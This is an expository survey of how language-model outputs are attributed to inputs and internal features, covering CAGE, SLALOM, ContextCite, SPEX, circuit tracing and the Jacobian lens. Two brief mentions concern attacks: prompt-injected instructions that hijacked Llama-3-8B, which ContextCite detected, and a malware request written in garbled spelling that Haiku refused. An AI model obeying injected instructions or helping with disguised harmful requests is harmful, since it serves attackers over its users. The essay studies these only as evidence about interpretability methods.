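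At any single point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank the inputs identically, because $p_j$ in the second equation is the same for every input. Deleting one word at a time from the full prompt also gives the same ranking for both. The rankings differ here because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and $p_j$ changes along that path. Suppose one word raises the log-probability from −6 to −2 in the first half of the path, and another raises it from −2 to −0.5 in the second half. The words score 4 and 1.5 for the log-probability. For the probability, they score 0.13 and 0.47, because the first word raises it from 0.002 to 0.135 and the second raises it from 0.135 to 0.607.

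These examples show that the rankings can change, but the evidence on how much they change is limited. It comes from a single author, who tested one attribution method on short factual answers. Nguyen's employer develops interpretable language models, including the masked-diffusion model in the same paper. Integrated Gradients works poorly on OLMoE because changes in expert routing along the path prevent the scores from adding up as they should, so numerical error may account for some of the changes in ranking.

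### Why one token and not another

Even when the analyst has stated all five elements, "why did the model write this token?" may be too broad a question. For the input "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that standard methods such as gradient × input usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That score is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead of them.

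They therefore explain why the model preferred one token, the target $y_t$, to a specific alternative, the foil $y_f$. For gradient × input, the contrastive score of input token $i$ is

$$S^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, and $x_i$ is the embedding of the input token. "Dog" now counts in favour of "barking" over "crying", and "stop" counts in favour of "barking" over "walking". A contrast also settles one of the disagreements in Nguyen's experiment. The average that the log-probability subtracts is the same for the target and the foil, so it cancels out, and logits and log-probabilities give identical contrastive scores.

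Yin and Neubig tested the idea on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" makes "herself" correct and "himself" wrong. They scored each method by the average of 1/rank for the deciding word, which is 1 if that word always ranks first. For gender agreement in GPT-2, the contrast raised this average from 0.47 to 0.79 for gradient × input, and from 0.76 to 0.96 for a method that erases one word at a time. Random scores achieved 0.72, so the standard version of gradient × input was worse than chance.

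The contrast did not always help. For choices such as "mouse" or "mice" after "this", adding it lowered the figure for gradient × input from 0.98 to 0.51. The deciding word usually comes right before the noun in these sentences, so a method that tends to highlight the preceding token finds it without a contrast. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods, a contrast helped more the farther the deciding word was from the prediction.

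Contrastive explanations helped human readers only slightly. Ten graduate students in machine learning had to guess which of two words GPT-2 considered more likely. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time without a contrast and 64.6% with one. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, they were right 52.3% of the time with either contrastive method, barely above the 50% expected from chance.

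Yin and Neubig's translation examples show why an analyst may want to include the generated prefix in the attribution. Given "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today", a model has written "J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et" and continues with "il". If the question is why it wrote "il", the English word "vase" gets credit. If the question is why it wrote "il" instead of the feminine "elle", the French words "nouveau vase" also get credit, because they show that the noun is masculine. An attribution restricted to the English sentence would miss them. In another example, a model translates "your" as the formal "votre". The standard explanation highlights only English words, although English has no equivalent distinction. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also highlights the polite French forms "Vous" and "pouvez".

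### Tracing credit back through the answer

A user who wants an explanation in terms of the prompt still needs to know where the intermediate text came from. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz propose a method called CAGE for tracing this. CAGE can give credit to generated sentences, but it then redistributes that credit to the sentences that influenced them.

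A model is given the prompt "Ana has three boxes. Each box holds four pens. She gives away five pens." and answers "There are 12 pens. Seven remain." An attribution method might assign 60% of the influence on "Seven remain" to "There are 12 pens" and 40% to the third sentence of the prompt. An analyst who counts only the prompt's direct influence would give the first two sentences a score of zero. CAGE also counts the influence that passes through "There are 12 pens." If that sentence depends equally on the first two prompt sentences, each of them receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the third keeps its 0.4.

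In general, CAGE applies an attribution method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the scores for each sentence so that they sum to one. This gives a matrix $A$ whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the influence of sentence $j$ on sentence $i$. The total influence, including every indirect route, is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum has a finite number of nonzero terms because a sentence can only influence later ones.

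Walker and Ewetz call explanations based on direct influence incomplete. Whether that is fair depends on which output the analyst is explaining. If it is the whole answer about the pens, the direct method credits the boxes, because they influenced "There are 12 pens". The boxes get no credit only if the analyst explains "Seven remain" on its own.

Walker and Ewetz added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences whose share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 when the underlying method replaced one sentence at a time. But the highest coverage for any model was only 0.64. The measure also favours explanations that spread the credit evenly, so a correct explanation would have lost points if one sentence had mattered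 much more than the others.

They also blanked out prompt sentences in order of importance and recorded how quickly the probability of the answer fell. CAGE's order worked better in all 120 comparisons, sometimes by as little as 0.001. The average improvement was 16% for arithmetic and 11% for two other datasets.

Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against an answer. In the table from Miglani and colleagues, "Palm Coast" had a score of −0.88 for "hiking", which CAGE would treat as no influence. Walker and Ewetz found that negative scores made influences flip sign repeatedly and grow out of control as they passed from sentence to sentence. They report that results were consistently worse when they allowed negative scores or did not scale the scores to one. But in their figures for Qwen 3 8B, a method based on attention and gradients did slightly better without the scaling.

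Because of the scaling, CAGE also always attributes a generated sentence entirely to earlier text, and ultimately to the prompt, even if the model produced it from what it learned in training. For the invented strike, CAGE would divide the full credit among sentences of the prompt, however weak their influence was. CAGE avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it cannot be used to answer Cohen-Wang and colleagues' question of whether a statement is made up.

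*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) treats each unit of a model's reasoning as a variable in a causal model and estimates how it affects the log-probability of later units. The number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, the method's scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of the alternatives tested. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores and explains how the log-probability of a fixed response changes when the analyst masks the context tokens under study. This description covers most of Nguyen's list: the score, the output, the eligible tokens and what stays fixed.

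### Whether this is still ordinary attribution

A defender of the classifier view can accept nearly all of this. Settling the five elements gives the analyst the list of parts and the single number that LIME and Shapley values require. Even CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method at every step.

Ordinary attribution also depends on the analyst's choices, such as the baseline and the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nguyen's correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 are no worse than that. The difference between logits, log-probabilities and probabilities affects every classifier with a softmax output, not only models that generate text. Of Nguyen's comparisons, only the one that makes the generated prefix ineligible depends on the model reading its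 own output.

The bank may be unsure how to measure the importance of income, but it knows that income is an input and the score is an output. Generated text has no such fixed division, because "chien" is an output at one step and an input at the next. No attribution method can determine whether the word should receive credit, be held fixed or be explained itself, since that depends on what the user wants to know.

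This supports a weaker claim than Nguyen's. Any program that calculates scores already fixes the five elements in its code, so the scores have a definite meaning for someone who reads the code. The problem arises when an analyst presents them without that information, as coloured text in which some words are darker than others. All three settings in the translation example also keep "Le chien est noir" as written, so the scores describe what made that sentence more or less likely. A user who wants to know what the model would have written for a different English sentence has to have the model translate that sentence.

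## The dispute over whether the effects of words add up

Most of the methods so far explain the chosen number by giving one score to each word or sentence. Separate scores work for the bank because its formula is a sum. If income contributes 30 points and missed payments take away 16, anyone can work out what happens when one or both change. Word scores support the same kind of prediction only if the effects of the words roughly add up. Leemann and colleagues proved that a transformer cannot compute a sum of word effects, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such a sum often predicts a language model's behaviour well.

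### What happens when a word is repeated

Leemann and colleagues consider a classifier that reads a text and returns the log-odds of one class against another, such as a favourable against an unfavourable review. An additive model of a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ has the form

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t)$ is the weight of token $t$ at position $i$. Suppose $b$ is zero and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 at every position. Then "perfect" scores 1.5, "perfect perfect" scores 3, and ten copies score 15.

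Now take a transformer with one layer that doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings. Every copy of "perfect" has the same embedding, so every copy also has the same key and the same value vector $v$. The query matches all $n$ keys equally well, and softmax gives each copy a weight of $1/n$. The output of attention is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v = v$$

for any number of copies. The layer adds this to the embedding at the position where the classifier reads its result. That embedding is also the same for every $n$, and everything after it is a fixed function. So the transformer gives one copy of "perfect" and ten copies the same score, while the additive model has to change by $w_n(\text{perfect})$ when the $n$-th copy arrives. The two can agree only if that weight is zero. Applying the argument to every token and position leaves only additive models that are constant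 or depend on the first token alone.

More attention heads make no difference, because each head computes its own average. More layers make no difference either, because after the first layer every position holds the same vector whatever the length of the text, so the second layer also averages identical vectors. In a GPT-style model, position $i$ averages over only the first $i$ tokens, but the attention weights still sum to one. The argument also applies to the difference between the logits of two candidate next tokens, which a language model likewise calculates from the vector at one position.

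### From the proof to real transformers

Real transformers do use position vectors, which could tell the network how long a text is. Leemann and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in practice. To produce a sum, the feed-forward part of the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size could handle separately. (BERT is a 2018 transformer from Google that reads a whole text at once.)

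This plausibility argument has a gap, because the network doesn't need a separate answer for each text. If attention is spread equally over all words, its output is the average of the words' weights, and multiplying that average by the number of words gives the sum. In a GPT-style model, the position vector of the last token indicates the number of words, and feed-forward networks can approximate the product of two numbers over a limited range.

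BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every text. If attention weights are equal and $n$ copies of "perfect" follow the marker, its share of the average is $1/(n+1)$. That share shrinks as $n$ grows, so the output can depend on the number of copies after all. Leemann and colleagues' proof treats the marker as an ordinary token. It therefore holds for a model that must match the sum on every sequence, including those without a marker, but it doesn't cover the texts that BERT receives.

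For real models, the case therefore rests on experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with weights between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew each text's label at random so that its true log-odds were the sum of the word weights. They trained BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, GPT-2 and fully connected networks on this data. On texts that repeat "perfect", the fully connected networks came close to the correct straight line, while the transformers' outputs were almost constant at every depth. Such texts almost never occurred in training, where "perfect" made up one word in twenty.

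The results from a BERT model with four layers are more concrete:

| Text | Log-odds of the favourable class |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To match the first four rows, an additive model must give a second "perfect" a weight of 0 and a second "worst" a weight of 0.1. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's output is zero. This BERT model had both position vectors and a marker, and it still behaved much more like an average than a sum.

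### Two numbers for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages too. In SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, each token has a value $v$, which is the log-odds it produces on its own, and an importance $s$, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose one token has $v = 2$ and $s = 0$, and another has $v = -1$ and $s = \ln 3$. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the result is

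$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-1) = -0.25$$

The pair scores −0.25, but adding the two tokens' values would give 1, which points to the opposite class. Repeating the favourable token on its own leaves the score at 2, as in the proof. Adding a second copy of it to the pair raises the score to 0.2, because the unfavourable token then has a smaller share of the weight.

An analyst can recover these numbers from a model that follows the formula exactly. Running it on each token alone gives the values, 2 and −1. Running it on the pair gives −0.25, which is a quarter of the way from −1 to 2. The favourable token therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the importances differ by $\ln 3$. For $|V|$ different tokens, this takes $2|V| - 1$ runs. Leemann and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable on real models, so they fit SLALOM to thousands of altered texts instead.

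Leemann and colleagues tested SLALOM by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The other surrogate methods did about as well as layer-wise relevance propagation, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that linear surrogates may not be able to do better.

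The second number was less useful for ranking words. Another test inserted tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier returned to its original prediction. Using a single score that combined value and importance, the better version of SLALOM matched SHAP's average result on film reviews, 0.032 (lower is better). SLALOM may therefore add little for an analyst who only wants to know which words matter most. These tests used small sentiment classifiers and did not examine generated text.

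SLALOM also replaces one restriction with another, because its weighted average can never lie outside the range of the values it averages. In the "not good" example, the log-odds of "negative" were about −1.9 with "not" alone, −4.0 with "good" alone and −0.5 with both. SLALOM cannot fit these numbers because −0.5 is outside the range from −4.0 to −1.9. It can describe one word outweighing another, but not one word reversing the meaning of the next or two favourable words reinforcing each other. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

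### A sum that predicts well

To trace a model's statement back to a supplied text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove whole sentences and measure how the probability of the statement changes. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Split the text into $d$ sentences.
2. Make a shortened version in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying. Let $m_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it doesn't.
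3. Calculate the probability $p(m)$ that the model would write the same statement after reading the shortened version.
4. Repeat this for a few dozen versions, and fit a linear model to the log-odds.

The linear model is

$$\log \frac{p(m)}{1 - p(m)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, m_i$$

and the weights $w_i$ are the scores. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, but ContextCite counts all versions equally, including those that have lost half their sentences.

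In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite estimated a weight for each sentence from only 32 runs, whereas ordinary regression would need at least 98. So few runs can be enough because few sentences matter, and the number of runs that LASSO needs grows with $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of relevant sentences and $d$ is the total number. Two sentences were mainly responsible for this answer. The measured log-odds fell into four groups, depending on which of the two remained, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the separate effects.

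Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method with the linear datamodeling score, which they took from research on training data. The analyst draws new random versions $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(r)}$, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each, and compares the totals with the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(m^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{r},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i\, m_i^{(j)}\Big\}_{j=1}^{r}\Big)$$

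Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation.

The ContextCite paper tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require facts from several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity in meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. More runs, up to 256, could improve it. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller evaluation on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again did better than the alternatives.

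In 91 cases, an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the text took control of Llama-3-8B's answer, and ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score in 90 of them. This shows that the method can find a single dominant sentence. It is little evidence on whether the effects of sentences add up, because finding one dominant effect doesn't require adding it to others.

### Why the two results are compatible

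Under the theorem, no fixed set of weights can reproduce an idealised transformer on every possible text. ContextCite fits new weights for each text and statement, and they only have to predict what happens to shortened versions of that text. It also allows some error.

Under SLALOM's formula, a model that is not additive in general can be nearly additive around one long text. Suppose a text has 100 equally important tokens, ten with a value of 2 and ninety with a value of 0. Its score is their average, 0.2. Removing one of the ten lowers the score by 0.0182, and removing two lowers it by 0.0367, almost exactly twice as much. When each token has a small weight in the average, removing it barely changes the weights of the others. In the two-word text "worst perfect", by contrast, removing either word leaves the other with all the weight.

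The synthetic experiment by Leemann and colleagues also supports this reading. They fitted surrogates to 12 transformers on ordinary texts from the ten-word dataset, and the linear surrogate's mean squared error ranged from 0.20 to 0.51. SLALOM's error was lower every time, ranging from 0.07 to 0.28. But the true log-odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied roughly as much, the linear surrogate left only about 4% to 9% of the variation unexplained. The same kinds of models had failed badly on repeated copies of "perfect".

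The size of the units matters as well. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words in DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, ContextCite still did at least as well as the alternatives, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. They suggest two reasons: a statement may depend on many words, which would make 32 runs too few, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. More runs would help with the first problem but not with the second. (Removing a sentence can also change what a later pronoun refers to.)

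### When two sentences state the same fact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to fail when several sentences contain the same information, though they did not test this. Suppose a report states twice that a plant closed in May, and a model correctly answers "May" when a user asks for the month. Either sentence is enough for the model to be 95% sure. With neither, the probability is 5%. The log-odds are about 3 and −3, and a least-squares fit that counts the four cases equally has a constant of −1.5 and a weight of 3 for each sentence:

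| Sentences present | Actual log-odds | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | −1.5 |
| only one of them (two cases) | 3 | 1.5 |
| both | 3 | 4.5 |

Removing one sentence from the full report lowers the probability of "May" from 99% to 95%, but the surrogate predicts a drop to 82%. The surrogate is off by 1.5 in every case, yet its linear datamodeling score over the four cases is 0.82, because the score depends only on the order of the cases and the surrogate puts the report without either sentence last. A surrogate can therefore score high despite large errors in the effects it predicts.

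Removing one sentence at a time gives both sentences a score of zero, as it did for the lawyer in Palm Coast, so a reader could easily conclude that the report did not affect the answer.

The problem grows with the number of copies. If $c$ sentences state the fact, each has a least-squares weight of $6/2^{c-1}$. With five copies the weight is 0.375, and with ten it is 0.012, which the LASSO penalty would probably reduce to zero. When half the sentences disappear at random, another copy almost always remains, so no single copy seems to matter. Shapley values fall more slowly, and each of the ten copies would get 0.6.

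One of ContextCite's examples may be a case of this. Llama-3-8B read a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin and correctly answered that he represented the Liberal Party. No sentence scored above 0.04, while the highest score in an example with a news summary was 34. The article may mention the party in many places, or the model may have known the answer from its training. The analyst can't tell which from the scores alone, but can remove every mention of the party at once and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking how well the surrogate predicts a few held-out shortened versions before trusting its scores.

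### Adding the interactions

An analyst can also keep the sum and give it extra terms for groups of words or sentences. If $m$ again records which inputs are present, any function of $m$ can be written exactly as

$$f(m) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} m_i}\, F(T)$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of inputs, including the empty one. This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs, and a large $F(T)$ for a group of two or more means that its members interact. In the example of the plant, the empty group has a coefficient of 1.5, and each sentence and the pair have −1.5. The linear surrogate keeps every term except the one for the pair, which is why it is off by exactly 1.5 each time.

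The difficulty is the number of groups, since a text with 100 inputs has about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few coefficients are large. The method chooses which inputs to mask so that the model's outputs can be combined into sums of known sets of coefficients. Because large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which inputs are in its group, and an error-correcting code identifies the group from the pattern. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. With 100 inputs, it needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of them.

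One example in the SPEX paper is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, although "fails" is not positive on its own. SPEX assigns the positive effect to the two words together. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

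Butler and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find interactions by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a group has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure because they add one condition at a time. Their method, ProxySPEX, runs the language model on randomly masked texts, trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It works less well when interactions don't have this nested structure.

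The ProxySPEX experiments later tested linear surrogates too, comparing ProxySPEX with LASSO, the regression behind ContextCite, on four datasets. In one, the inputs were sentences from Wikipedia articles and Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers. In another, the inputs were individual words. Faithfulness was measured by R², which penalises errors in size as well as in order, on 1,000 new masked versions of each text. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. The gap widened with more runs because LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving, so part of the linear surrogate's error comes from its linear form rather than a shortage of data.

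SHAP predicted much less accurately. Butler and colleagues report that its R² could be below zero in the earlier SPEX experiments, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The plant example shows how this can happen. With ten copies of the fact, each has a Shapley value of 0.6, so SHAP predicts that removing five would lower the log-odds from 3 to 0, but they would stay at 3.

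These gains require many more runs than ContextCite uses. For a text of 128 sentences, the comparison used about 1,800 to 7,200 runs, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256. Butler and colleagues also concede that interactions are harder to interpret than separate scores. In the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of its full set of trees.

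## The case for explaining output by what happens inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Word scores for this prompt would probably be high for "Dallas" and "capital", and SPEX might add an interaction between the two. But the natural explanation is that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so no set of word scores can include it.

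Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what networks compute internally, argue that an explanation should identify variables inside the model and show that changing them changes the output. They consider the input words the wrong parts for an explanation because the next token depends on what the model has computed from those words. LIME and Shapley values use only the model's outputs for altered prompts. If two models gave the same probabilities for every altered prompt, their word scores would be identical, even if one worked out an intermediate fact before answering and the other had memorised the answer.

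Linear approximation is still useful in this approach, where it relates internal variables to each other or to the output. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published two methods that use it in different ways.

### Sums of learned features

The feed-forward parts of a transformer consist of neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Neurons would be the obvious variables to name, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the feed-forward parts with different units. They call these units features, but they are learned parts of the computation, not parts of the input like the features that LIME scores. The transcoder calculates

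$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of the learned features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstructed feed-forward output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for activity, so only a few learned features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them, of which about 235 are active per token. Researchers label a learned feature mainly by reading texts in which it is active.

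Two nonlinear operations remain between one learned feature and the next: attention, and the normalisation that divides each vector by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and these divisors at their values for the prompt under study. The effect of learned feature $s$ on learned feature $t$ is then a weight times an activation, and the total input to $t$ is a sum:

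$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The input to a learned feature is a sum of contributions, like the bank's formula. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 4. A "Texas" feature contributes 3 × 2 = 6, a "say a capital" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, and a third contributes −1. The total is 7, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without "Texas" the total is 1, and the feature is inactive. The inputs to each feature add up exactly, but because of the threshold, effects across several steps may not.

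The researchers also add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct on that prompt, so the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, since the two models can diverge once anything changes.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the prompt's tokens through the learned features and error terms to the candidate next tokens. To find the most influential nodes, the researchers add up the influence along every path with the same matrix series that CAGE uses for sentences. As with CAGE, they have to remove negative values first.

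### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed the graph for the Dallas prompt and grouped similar learned features by hand. In the main path, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shorter path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activations of these groups in Haiku itself:

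| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes weaker, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the "California" group by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The Sacramento result is the strongest evidence for an intermediate step, because it is hard to see why a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would produce Sacramento. However, the researchers inhibited a group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

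After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A local attribution for "rabbit" could assign importance to "starving", which Haiku had written itself. But Lindsey and colleagues found that learned features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Part of the explanation for "rabbit" is therefore activity that occurred before Haiku wrote the rest of the line. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

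### What the graphs miss

The error terms guarantee a perfect match on the prompt under study, so a fairer test leaves them out. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy predictions by covering only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was less accurate than the one for the 18-layer model, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5%.

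The graphs are better at identifying which learned features affect each other than at predicting how much. When the researchers removed learned features one at a time, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. But when they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model with its error terms, the two diverged more with each layer, and the predicted effect sizes could be badly wrong.

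Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because it follows "Aunt", but the graph does not show this. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945 without showing how Haiku recognised the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between learned features and adds these interactions to the graph.

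Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. In one failure, a user asked for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the prompt.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

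The Jacobian lens does not require a second network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start with the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ that the model holds at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to this vector affects the final layer at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these first-order effects, and the lens uses its average:

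$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and yields one matrix per layer. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

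Here $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector and $W_U$ turns it into logits. The vector tends to make the model output the highest-scoring tokens, either immediately or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. Moving through the layers, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list in the order a person would calculate them.

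Averaging matters because a vector's effect in a single prompt depends on the question in that prompt. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It also raises the logit of one other word by 3, and that word is different in each prompt, such as "eight" when the question is about legs and "silk" when it is about webs. The other word has the largest increase in each prompt, but averaged over all ten, "spider" still rises by 1 and each of the other words by only 0.3. The average therefore separates the concept from its use in a particular prompt.

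The Jacobian lens, however, does not exactly reproduce the model's output for any prompt, whereas a detached Jacobian does so for the one prompt it is specific to. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens predicted the model's next token less well than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the final steps directly to the intermediate vector, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix. The tuned lens uses linear maps trained to match the model's output. But the Jacobian lens was better at finding intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, on a scale of 0 to 100. A linear approximation can thus predict the output well by skipping steps that an explanation should include.

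### Swapping one concept for another

A word on the list might only accompany the computation without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging concepts. Each token has its own direction in the lens, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. If $V$ contains the directions for "spider" and "ant" as columns, the new vector is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

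where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which extracts the two coordinates $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and everything outside these two directions stays the same. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs instead of 8.

The first experiment used 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one. The researchers replaced the intermediate concept with a random alternative from the same category and counted how often the answer matching the replacement became the most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer,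 and that the swaps didn't work only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8".

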